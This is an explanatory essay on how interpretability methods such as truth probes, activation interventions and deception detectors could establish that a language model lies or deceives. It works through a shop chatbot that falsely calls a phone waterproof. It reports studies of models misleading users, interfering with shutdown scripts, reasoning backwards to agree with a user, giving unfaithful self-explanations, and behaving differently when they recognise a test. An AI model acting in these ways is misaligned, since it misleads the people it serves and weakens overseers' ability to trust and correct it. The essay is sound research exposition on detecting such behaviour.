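If half of the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average error is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether the subject is singular.

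A probe can show that a network's activations carry certain information, but not that the network uses it. A telephone line likewise carries information about the caller's accent, though the telephone works the same way whatever the accent.

To test for use, Harding describes an intervention that makes probes for the property less certain and leaves probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the network then performs worse, it was using the information. Setting a whole component to zero is not a suitable test, because it removes everything the component carries. Harding gives an example with BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose an experimenter erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. BERT might have been using that information, but the intervention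 might also have scrambled the sentence's grammatical structure, which the same activations carry. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding suggests checking those that appear in a plausible rival explanation.

The test for misrepresentation starts from an error. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. Ordinary activation patching is a poor substitute because it inserts the value from another sentence, which corrects the error only if BERT represented that sentence correctly.

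*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops one of the three criteria, misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because this makes claims less general. For example, a finding about how a model judges grammar would not carry over to how it translates. Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. She also thinks that representation comes in degrees, and that if no intervention can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

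### Causal role and resemblance

Harding's tests apply once someone has proposed what a state represents. They don't explain what makes the state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have two main kinds of answer to that question.

Causal-role theories explain what a state represents by its causes and effects. Chalmers identifies two principles behind them, which he calls information and use. The information principle says that a state represents whatever it correlates with in the right conditions, such as those of training. The use principle says that it represents whatever the resulting behaviour is directed at. Reading the texts that activate a direction gives evidence about information, and steering gives evidence about use. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often leaves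 the content indeterminate. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two.

According to theories of structural resemblance, a state represents something through its place in a system of states that has the same structure as the things they represent. Dots on a map stand for towns because the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns. Some language models contain a circle of points for the weekdays. On this view, one of those points represents Wednesday because it lies between the points for Tuesday and Thursday. A researcher who held a causal-role theory could study the Wednesday point by itself, but a structural theory would require studying the whole circle.

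Resemblance is easy to find. We can match a circle of seven points to the days of the week in 14 ways that keep neighbouring days together, by starting at any of the seven points and going in either direction. We can match it to the seven notes of a scale just as well. To find out which point represents Wednesday, a researcher has to see which texts activate each point or what the model does when that point is altered, and both are evidence about causal role.

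A network trained to play the board game Othello satisfies both kinds of theory reasonably well. Researchers could use probes to determine from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations so that a black tile on one square became a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The network therefore used the information in its activations, and those states together formed a model of the board.

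Content may also depend on things outside the network. Hilary Putnam argued that "water" refers to H₂O when we say it, but would refer to something else on a planet where a different clear liquid filled the rivers, even if the speakers' brains were otherwise just like ours. If he was right, researchers can't always determine the full content of a state from the activations alone. Chalmers suggests using facts about the environment where they are available, and otherwise settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

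### From a proposition to an attitude

The sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is large" expresses what philosophers call a proposition, whereas a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a model's activation space does not assert anything. The difference matters because, as Chalmers points out, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system can also have different attitudes to the same proposition. It might believe that a war has broken out, have the outbreak of war as a goal, or suppose for the sake of argument that a war has broken out.

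Chalmers therefore proposes that interpretability should aim to find a system's propositional attitudes, meaning what it believes, wants and intends. The ideal tool would be a "thought log", a running list of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

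The project has a precedent in what philosophers call radical interpretation. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, and David Lewis asked how one could do it from all the physical facts about the person. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, because nobody has all those facts about anyone, but researchers who study a neural network have nearly all the equivalent facts about it.

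No current method gives researchers a log of a model's thoughts. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers garble the words "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", restore the original activations one place at a time, and look for the places where this brings back "Paris". In the best-known study, they then edited the model at such a place so that it put the tower in Rome, and the edited model advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower, whereas a person who believed the tower was in Rome would.

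Probes are also limited because training them requires examples with known answers. Researchers can look up whether a statement is true, but they have no list of a model's goals, so probes mostly find states that resemble beliefs. Sparse autoencoders can be trained without such examples, but the features they find look more like concepts than whole propositions. A model's chain of thought consists of propositions and may include goals, but its account of what led to the answer can be incomplete or wrong.

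### Four requirements for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for a more specific kind of internal state, one that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. They say such a state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements.

- Accuracy: the state mostly matches the facts on questions that the model should get right. Disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will, are no use for testing this.
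- Coherence: the state fits together logically. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding the state works for cities, numbers, plants and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper.

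Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use requirements correspond to Harding's information and use criteria. Their coherence and uniformity requirements are new. They admit that they include uniformity partly for the researcher's convenience, because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody could measure.

No single requirement is enough. Researchers can only test accuracy on well-settled facts, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners". Requiring coherence doesn't rule out several of these alternatives. Requiring that the model use the state doesn't obviously rule them out either, since a model that learned to predict human writing might well rely on what most people believe. To separate truth from popular opinion, researchers need sentences where the two differ and somebody knows the right answer.

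### The history of truth probes

Researchers had begun testing some of these requirements before Herrmann and Levinstein set them out. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", roughly half of them true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran the statements through the language models OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from the activations whether each statement was true. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about one subject. Its accuracy was high. Azaria and Mitchell described their aim as extracting the model's internal belief.

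Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, with similar success. They noticed that the statements contained almost no negations, so they wrote some negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy across three layers. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
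|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored below 20 per cent on the negated facts, because it would have been wrong wherever it was right on the original statements. The probes did better than that but worse than guessing. They may have responded partly to whether the words in a sentence usually go together, which is a good sign of truth only when there is no "not". The probes in the last row still did poorly, even though they had been trained on the original version of every statement they were tested on.

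In 2022, Burns and colleagues had instead trained a probe without labels for which statements were true, mainly by requiring the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation to add up to one. This enforces part of the coherence requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein report that this method was also fragile, and attribute this to the many properties besides truth that are coherent in this sense.

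In 2023 Marks and Tegmark responded to these failures with new sets of statements and a test for use. They looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, then shifted a model's activations along it while asking the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true. If such shifts regularly make the model answer wrongly, it was probably using the direction to tell true from false. Williams and colleagues count this as progress towards showing that the states affect outputs as beliefs should. However, a belief that Paris is in France should also affect what the model says about booking trains, which a test of true-or-false answers does not cover. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between statements that a city is in a country and statements that it is not, which counts against uniformity.

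The models in all these experiments are now old, and most were small even then, but later work has not removed the doubts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of true and false statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods make three flawed assumptions, and they replace the usual probe with one that can sort statements into more than two classes. The extra classes help partly because a two-class probe has to label every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it.

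Role-play also makes it unclear whose beliefs a probe measures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions as characters who reject the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and ran eight existing probes on the 8,916 answers. A probe should flag the character's falsehoods if it tracks what the model takes to be true, but not if it tracks what the character believes. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character.

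In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and confirmed the belief by reading their chains of thought. Probes that worked on models told to lie did much worse on the 13 models, and Cooney concludes that current methods cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have no independent record of a model's beliefs to check a probe against, except for beliefs the model writes in its chain of thought.

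### Lying and deceiving

On the usual philosophical definition, to lie is to assert something false that one does not believe. A novelist who writes false sentences isn't lying, because novelists don't assert them. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something false. Somebody who gives wrong directions by mistake causes a false belief without deceiving anyone.

A speaker can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American case *Bronston v. United States*. A lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. His answer was true, but it suggested that he had never had personal accounts in Swiss banks, when in fact he had.

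Both definitions require mental states that language models may not have, so some philosophers use weaker ones. Leonard Dung defines deception by an AI system as behaviour that causes false beliefs, or allows them to continue, and that occurs because these beliefs serve the system's goals. A still weaker definition, which Williams and colleagues discuss, counts a model as deceptive if it keeps giving misleading answers when users will predictably misunderstand them. The choice of definition determines how much researchers can prove from internal evidence.

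| Definition | What the system needs | What internal evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | A belief and the ability to assert | That a belief-like state contradicts the output; whether the output is an assertion depends on the context too |
| Deception, traditional | An intention to cause a false belief | That the system represents the listener's belief and aims to make it false |
| Deception, Dung's definition | Goals, in a sense that may not require a mind | That the output depends on the false belief's serving a goal |
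| Deception, purely behavioural | Nothing internal | How the misleading answers come about, but not whether they count as deception |

Williams and colleagues point out that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states presupposes one of the richer notions of deception, on which misleading behaviour is not enough. If it were enough, researchers could establish deception by observing what a model writes and how users interpret it.

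Berger tested whether truth probes also detect misleading truths. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a false one and a true but misleading one. When the question was what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Given two examples and asked to mislead without lying, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8b 67 times. The third model, Mistral-7B, did no better than chance. Probes trained on isolated statements flagged 79 to 84 per cent of the lies but only 47 to 57 per cent of the misleading truths. When the training statements were presented as answers to questions, the probes flagged 17 to 26 percentage points more of the misleading truths.

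Berger interprets the low rates at which truth probes flag misleading answers as a blind spot. Because these answers are true, a perfect truth probe would flag none of them, so the rates are also evidence that the probes do not track truth alone. The probes classified answers that Berger supplied and the models only read, so the experiment does not show what happens inside a model that is misleading someone. Berger recommends looking for representations of what the listener believes, which the concept of deception requires and truth probes are not designed to detect.

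### Whether language models have intentions

The simplest argument against ascribing intentions to a language model is that it only predicts the next word. Murray Shanahan has argued on these grounds that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, and the same reasoning would imply that it doesn't want or intend anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewarded with how the trained system works. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it produced people who keep track of the truth about many things. A network trained on prediction might likewise represent facts or pursue goals because doing so helps it predict.

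Other objections are harder to answer. Intentions are usually taken to be mental states, and it is highly controversial whether language models have minds. Economists can find out what people want by offering them bets, but this may not work for a model, which cannot spend its winnings and may not have preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein added in 2024 that these models do no long-term planning and act only by producing text. This is less true of more recent AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Role-play is still a problem. If a model pursues one aim when playing a villain and the opposite aim when playing a hero, an intention found in its activations may belong only to the character.

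The argument for attributing beliefs and desires to a system is that they explain its behaviour by showing what many different actions have in common, which a bare record of the computation would miss. Chalmers holds that part of what it is to have beliefs and desires is to act regularly in ways that would bring about the desired outcome if the beliefs were correct. For those who doubt that models have minds, he offers a less demanding notion, on which even a thermostat has a certain temperature as its goal.

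Knowing that a model has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does would not settle whether the model deceives. A thermostat has one response to cold and no way to choose another, whereas a person who intends to mislead a listener will try a different story if the first one fails. A more demanding test is whether a system represents an outcome in advance, picks means that lead to it, and changes the means when circumstances change. Lindsey and colleagues found something close to the first two parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end the line were often already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different word. This is good evidence of planning over about a dozen words, but not of an aim that lasts through a conversation or concerns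 what the reader will believe.

Chalmers expects that disputes over whether such states are really beliefs or desires will be partly verbal, because each word covers several notions. If an intention must be conscious, experiments on activations cannot currently show that a model has one, so they cannot show that it deceives in the traditional sense. If an intention is a state that selects outputs for their expected effects, researchers can look for it by changing the expected effect and checking whether the model's output changes.

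## What would explain a deceptive behaviour

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The shop gives the model a data sheet that lists a certain phone as not waterproof, and asks it to present the products in a positive light. A customer writes, "I assume this phone is waterproof?", and the model answers "Yes". A probe on the activations just before the answer indicates that the phone is not waterproof. This result shows a mismatch between the activations and the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model deceived the customer, because deceit is only one of several things that could produce the mismatch.

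### Five accounts of one false answer

- Error: the activations contain the information from the data sheet, but the components that choose the answer don't use it.
- Role-play: the model treats the conversation as fiction and writes the lines of a pushy salesman.
- Ambiguous instruction: the model takes "present the products in a positive light" as an order to say yes to such questions.
- Agreement: the model tends to confirm whatever the user assumes.
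- Deceit: the model says yes because the customer will then believe that the phone is waterproof and buy it.

The probe counts against another possible explanation, that the model simply didn't know the truth. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detectors, older benchmarks often failed to separate ignorance from deception.

All five accounts fit the answer and the probe's reading, but they predict different results when somebody changes the conversation. For each account, the table shows whether the model's claim about the phone should be true or false after each change.

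| Change to the conversation | Error | Role-play | Instruction | Agreement | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer assumes that the phone is not waterproof | False | False | False | True | False |
| The shop adds that accuracy matters more than tone | False | Either | True | False | Either |
| The user tells the model to drop any role | False | True | False | False | False |
| The customer mentions having the data sheet open | False | Either | False | False | True |
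| The customer has already bought the phone and can't return it | False | Either | False | False | True |

These predictions assume that only one account explains the behaviour, but several may apply to a real model at once. Role-play is the hardest to distinguish from deceit, because a model playing a salesman who deceives fictional customers would also stop lying when the lie served no purpose.

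The last two rows resemble a test that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suggest for a dog in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues contrast the dog with a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe and would act differently against a different opponent. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

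### Apparent deceit with a simpler cause

Smith and colleagues examined several tests that researchers had used as examples of deception. One came from an early version of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. The model had to answer a multiple-choice question about viruses with a single letter, and the user claimed that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon. Google's model Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, as a model trying to mislead the user would. But it then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal.

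Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was inclined both to refuse and to obey the demand for a single letter, and gave a wrong letter as a compromise. They acknowledge that Gemma may instead have been trying to deceive but unable to suppress its usual disclaimer. Other models may interpret the same prompt differently.

Role-play explains other cases better. In a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret agent who must tell the President whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. Smith and colleagues also told models to stop role-playing and describe themselves, and the models almost always dropped the character. This is the change in the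 third row of the table.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it strong contrary evidence or used prompts close to jailbreaks. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief, so its false claim was sincere. This undermines a common way of labelling lies, in which researchers establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume the model has the same belief in another.

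Similar doubts arose about models that had interfered with a script meant to shut them down, which some observers took as evidence of self-preservation. The original instructions had given the models two conflicting demands. In 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the interference stopped.

This shows that a few easy changes to a prompt can refute an account of deceit before anyone looks inside the network, though it doesn't show that models never deceive.

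### From a mismatch to an explanation

To explain the phone case, researchers should first ask why the model answered "Yes" rather than "No". They can measure this contrast as the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No".

The explanation must then show that the internal states it cites have the content it assigns to them. An account of deceit needs at least three such states: one for the fact that the phone is not waterproof, one for what the customer believes or will believe, and one for the goal of making a sale. A truth probe tests only for the first. If that state is a belief, it should also affect the model's behaviour on other tasks. For example, the model should warn against water when it writes care instructions for the phone.

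Cooney used a test of this kind on models trained to assume the user was a woman or a man and to deny knowing the user's gender. Some of the tasks were translations into French, where grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. Models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they were trained to assume in 78 per cent of the tests on average, and those built on the slightly older Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60 per cent. Even a firmly held belief would not show in every test, because some tasks allow a neutral answer. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23 per cent of the time. Cooney surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

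Next, researchers have to intervene on the states. A small causal model shows what to expect. Let

- K = 1 if the model's internal state is that the phone is waterproof, and 0 if it is that the phone isn't;
- B = 1 if the model represents the customer as ready to believe a false answer, and 0 otherwise;
- G = 1 if the model aims at a sale, and 0 otherwise.

On the deceit account, the model answers "Yes" if

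K = 1, or both B = 1 and G = 1.

In the actual conversation, K = 0, B = 1 and G = 1. The table compares this account with two others. On the sales-habit account, the model says "Yes" whenever it is selling something, whatever the customer believes. On the error account, none of the three states affects the answer.

| Intervention | Deceit | Sales habit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
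| Set K to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set G to 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Set B to 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set G to 0 and K to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On all of these accounts, changing the belief alone does not change the answer. A salesman who will say anything for a sale says "Yes" whether or not he thinks it is true. His goal and his view of the customer cause the answer, while his belief makes it a lie. The belief affects the answer only once the goal is gone, as the third and last rows show. A researcher who intervened only on the truth direction would find no effect and might wrongly report an error. Other lies depend directly on the belief. For example, a model that picks a wrong letter on purpose has to keep track of the right one to avoid it.

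Interventions need controls, since almost any large disturbance to a network can turn a "Yes" into a "No". Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes counting only the effect beyond that of a control:

specificity = effect of the intended change − effect of the control change.

The share of the effect that the control reproduces is

R = |effect of the control| ÷ |effect of the intended change|,

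and Eftekharizadeh requires the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval to be below 0.5. For example, if suppressing the "sale" direction lowers the score gap by 4 and a control lowers it by 3, R is 0.75. Three quarters of the effect would have occurred without any information about sales.

An ordinary control is a random direction that resembles typical activations. For a stricter control, the researcher repeats the procedure that found the real direction, but on examples with scrambled labels. The researcher also has to check that removing the control direction changes the activations as much as removing the real one. Removing a direction v of length one from activations h subtracts (v · h)v, so two directions of the same length can produce changes of different sizes. If h = (3, 0.5), removing (1, 0) subtracts (3, 0), while removing (0, 1) subtracts only (0, 0.5).

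Researchers should also trace how the states affect the answer. Suppose that suppressing the "sale" direction makes the model answer that the phone isn't waterproof. This result fits both deceit and a sales habit. On the deceit account, the goal affects the answer only when B = 1, so setting B to 0 should remove the effect of G. In a related test, a customer mentions having the data sheet open and gets a true answer. If the deceit account is right, this is because the remark lowered B, and restoring B to its earlier value should bring the false answer back.

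The interventions and the traced route make the account causal. To be an account of deceit, it must also show that the answer depends on what the customer would come to believe, and that this belief serves a goal. Ruling out the rival explanations requires changing the conversation as well as the activations. The account should also predict the model's answers to new questions. If the model deceives to make a sale, it might exaggerate the phone's battery life, which the customer cannot easily check, but it should give the right price, which appears on the screen.

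A model could fail to meet this standard and still be deceptive. Smith and colleagues draw an analogy with a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. The program may have no internal state for this tactic, since each move can result from a fresh search through possible continuations. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour without a common internal cause. They don't think this exact mechanism is very plausible in language models, but the possibility means that failing to find a "deception" state is weak evidence of honesty.

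### How far deception probes get

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect deception from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on pairs of prompts in which the model stated simple facts after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

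Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney could reproduce this result only with what seemed to be a mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all answers instead of averaging each answer's scores first. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

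The probe was built to detect deception, and it does little to explain it. It shows that something in the activations differs between two kinds of answer. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which may trade on a secret tip and then has to report to its boss. A high score there could reflect deceit or role-play. We can't tell which from the probe's accuracy, or whether the state the probe reads affects the answer.

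Some researchers are more optimistic that deception has a common internal sign. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on lies in English perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The two could still be separated after the honest prompts were padded to the length of the lying ones. The transfer across languages makes it unlikely that the probe responded to particular English words. But the lies and the honest answers came from different prompts, so the probe may detect the request to lie, and the phone case contains no such request.

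*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a part of Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that they knew them. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B in this part, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using the activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. Comparing identical sentences is more informative, because a probe could otherwise seem to detect lies when it only detected the words "I do not know".

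Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They found directions by having models play honest and deceptive characters, then tested them against 1,000 random directions. On Llama and Qwen, their three main directions did no better than the random ones. On Gemma they reached only the edge of the random range, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it. These directions mostly tracked how a reply was worded.

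They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They took 60 questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. But the questions still differed, and a classifier that read only their text could tell the two sets apart 95 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent for a more closely matched set. The equivalent test for the phone would compare the false "Yes" with a true "Yes" about a phone that really is waterproof.

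This is better evidence that the activations carry the relevant knowledge, which is one part of the standard. It does little to explain why the model denied having that knowledge.

In Cooney's results, detector accuracy depends heavily on the source of the lies. The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, and guessing gives 0.50.

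| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's kind | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detectors did not all fail for the same reason. Cooney also used prompts to make ordinary models hide a belief about the user's gender. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill's did poorly even on these models, so it seems unsuited to this type of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that training the other models to lie had changed the state this probe relied on. If detectors for known lies respond to different things, their scores cannot be evidence for a single mechanism of deception.

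### Tracing a false statement to its source

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to a causal account of a false statement, though not of deceit. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. They traced the source of the 0.8 and found that it depended on the user's 4 and on the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer and presented the result as a calculation of the cosine.

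This account has a clear contrast, 0.8 rather than some other number, and a route from the user's suggestion to the false step. It also predicts that if the user had suggested 3, the model would have made the cosine about 0.6, which is easy to test. But the behaviour is best described as agreement with the user. Models of this kind cannot reliably work out such a cosine without a calculator, so there is little reason to think that the activations contained the right value and that the model contradicted it. The tracing also did not identify a state for what the user would believe, and the phone case would require both such a state and a right answer that the model contradicted.

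Developers have begun to describe interventions in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios when researchers suppressed representations associated with recognising an artificial test. This shows that such representations can affect behaviour, but not that the model had behaved well in order to mislead its testers. It could have learned to be more careful in text that looks like a test without having any belief about what testers would conclude.

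### When a model explains its own answer

The shop could ask the model why it said the phone was waterproof, and the model might reply that it had misread the data sheet. But the model computes this reply separately, after giving the answer, and might construct a plausible reason from the conversation without using whatever caused the answer.

Eftekharizadeh tested models' explanations of their own answers in a setting where one cause of the answer was known. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, the prompt stated that a domain expert had concluded that a certain option was right. That option was always wrong. The models then had to explain their choice.

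| Model | Rise in choosing the named option | Explanations that mentioned the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |

The expert's opinion had a large effect on the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. Either the computation that produces the explanation doesn't use the information about the expert, or it uses that information without mentioning it. Reading more explanations wouldn't show which is true.

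Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the models' internal activations, in one experiment copying them from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the explaining run by 0.194 on the chosen measure. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said.

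A further experiment used a direction that predicted the named option very accurately. Removing it from Llama-3.2-3B's activations had a larger effect than removing random directions of similar geometry. Many studies would have accepted this as proof that the explanation used the information about the option. But removing directions found from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, though the real and control changes differed in size.

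Changing the option the expert names also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion, so even a clear success would not have shown which change mattered. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the expert's opinion is "not established", since the explanation might depend on that opinion through a route the experiments did not cover.

In the phone example, the model's confession or denial would therefore be only weak evidence of whether it was deceitful. A chain of thought is more useful, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer can depend on it. If the model writes that the customer will buy the phone only if they think it is waterproof, and then says that it is, few people would insist on the other accounts. Smith and colleagues regard labels based on such statements as sound for current models. But researchers who label only openly stated deceit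 are testing whether their detector recognises statements of deceit, and they count every unstated case as honest.

### Deceit over many steps

A model may produce the word "Yes" in a single run of the network, but an AI agent can run the network thousands of times during a task and pass notes and results from software tools between runs. Suppose the shop's agent reads the data sheet on Monday and writes a note for later: "Tell customers the phone is fine in water." On Tuesday, the same model reads the note but not the data sheet, and assures a customer that the phone is waterproof.

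The activations on Tuesday need not contain any information about the truth. Someone who analysed only that run might correctly conclude that the model repeated what it had read, which is an honest mistake. The belief and the goal were present on Monday, when there was no customer to deceive. An explanation of the deceit has to cover the whole system, including the note, so it falls outside Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability, which includes only explanations of the model itself.

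The standard still applies if the variables include things outside the network. Researchers can look for the goal and the belief in Monday's activations and change them to see whether the model writes a different note. They can also edit the note to see whether Tuesday's customer gets a different answer. The note then has the same role as a layer's activations within a single run, but is much easier to read.

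It may be unclear whether any part of such a system represented the plan as a whole. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. Another copy of the model read the summaries and decided on the loans. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities and penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have planned to influence the decisions, but Smith and colleagues think a learned reflex is more likely. In that case, training had adapted the two copies to each other, and neither needed to represent what the other would conclude.

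Agents also make some accounts easier to test. When a chat model contradicts itself, there is often no way to tell which statement reflects its belief. An agent also takes actions, which can be compared with what it says. If the shop's agent tells customers that the phone is waterproof but marks water damage as "expected" on their repair forms, its actions suggest that it has the right information. Smith and colleagues think studies of such agents are promising but warn that longer tasks also allow more innocent explanations. What a model takes to be true can also change with its context, so a belief found at one step may be gone by the next.

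### Whether a correlation is enough for monitoring

A shop that wants to protect its customers from false answers may not care why the model gave one. Cooney distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the model believes it has a certain harmful goal.

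There are good reasons to settle for the weak hope. People monitor models to prevent harm, and a correlation can direct their attention to the right conversations. A model might also have a harmful goal that it does not represent well enough to lie about, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it. And all of Cooney's detectors worked better on more capable models, in tests on 31 models that were told to lie and ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights.

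The main objection is that a correlation may fail in the cases that matter most. Nobody has a collection of highly capable models that lie strategically about their goals, so nobody can measure how well a detector works on them. Researchers can build substitutes, but to show that a substitute is lying, they must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The tests therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. Cooney's most accurate detector, a second model that read the chains of thought, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars partly because Cooney had selected those models by what their chains of thought revealed.

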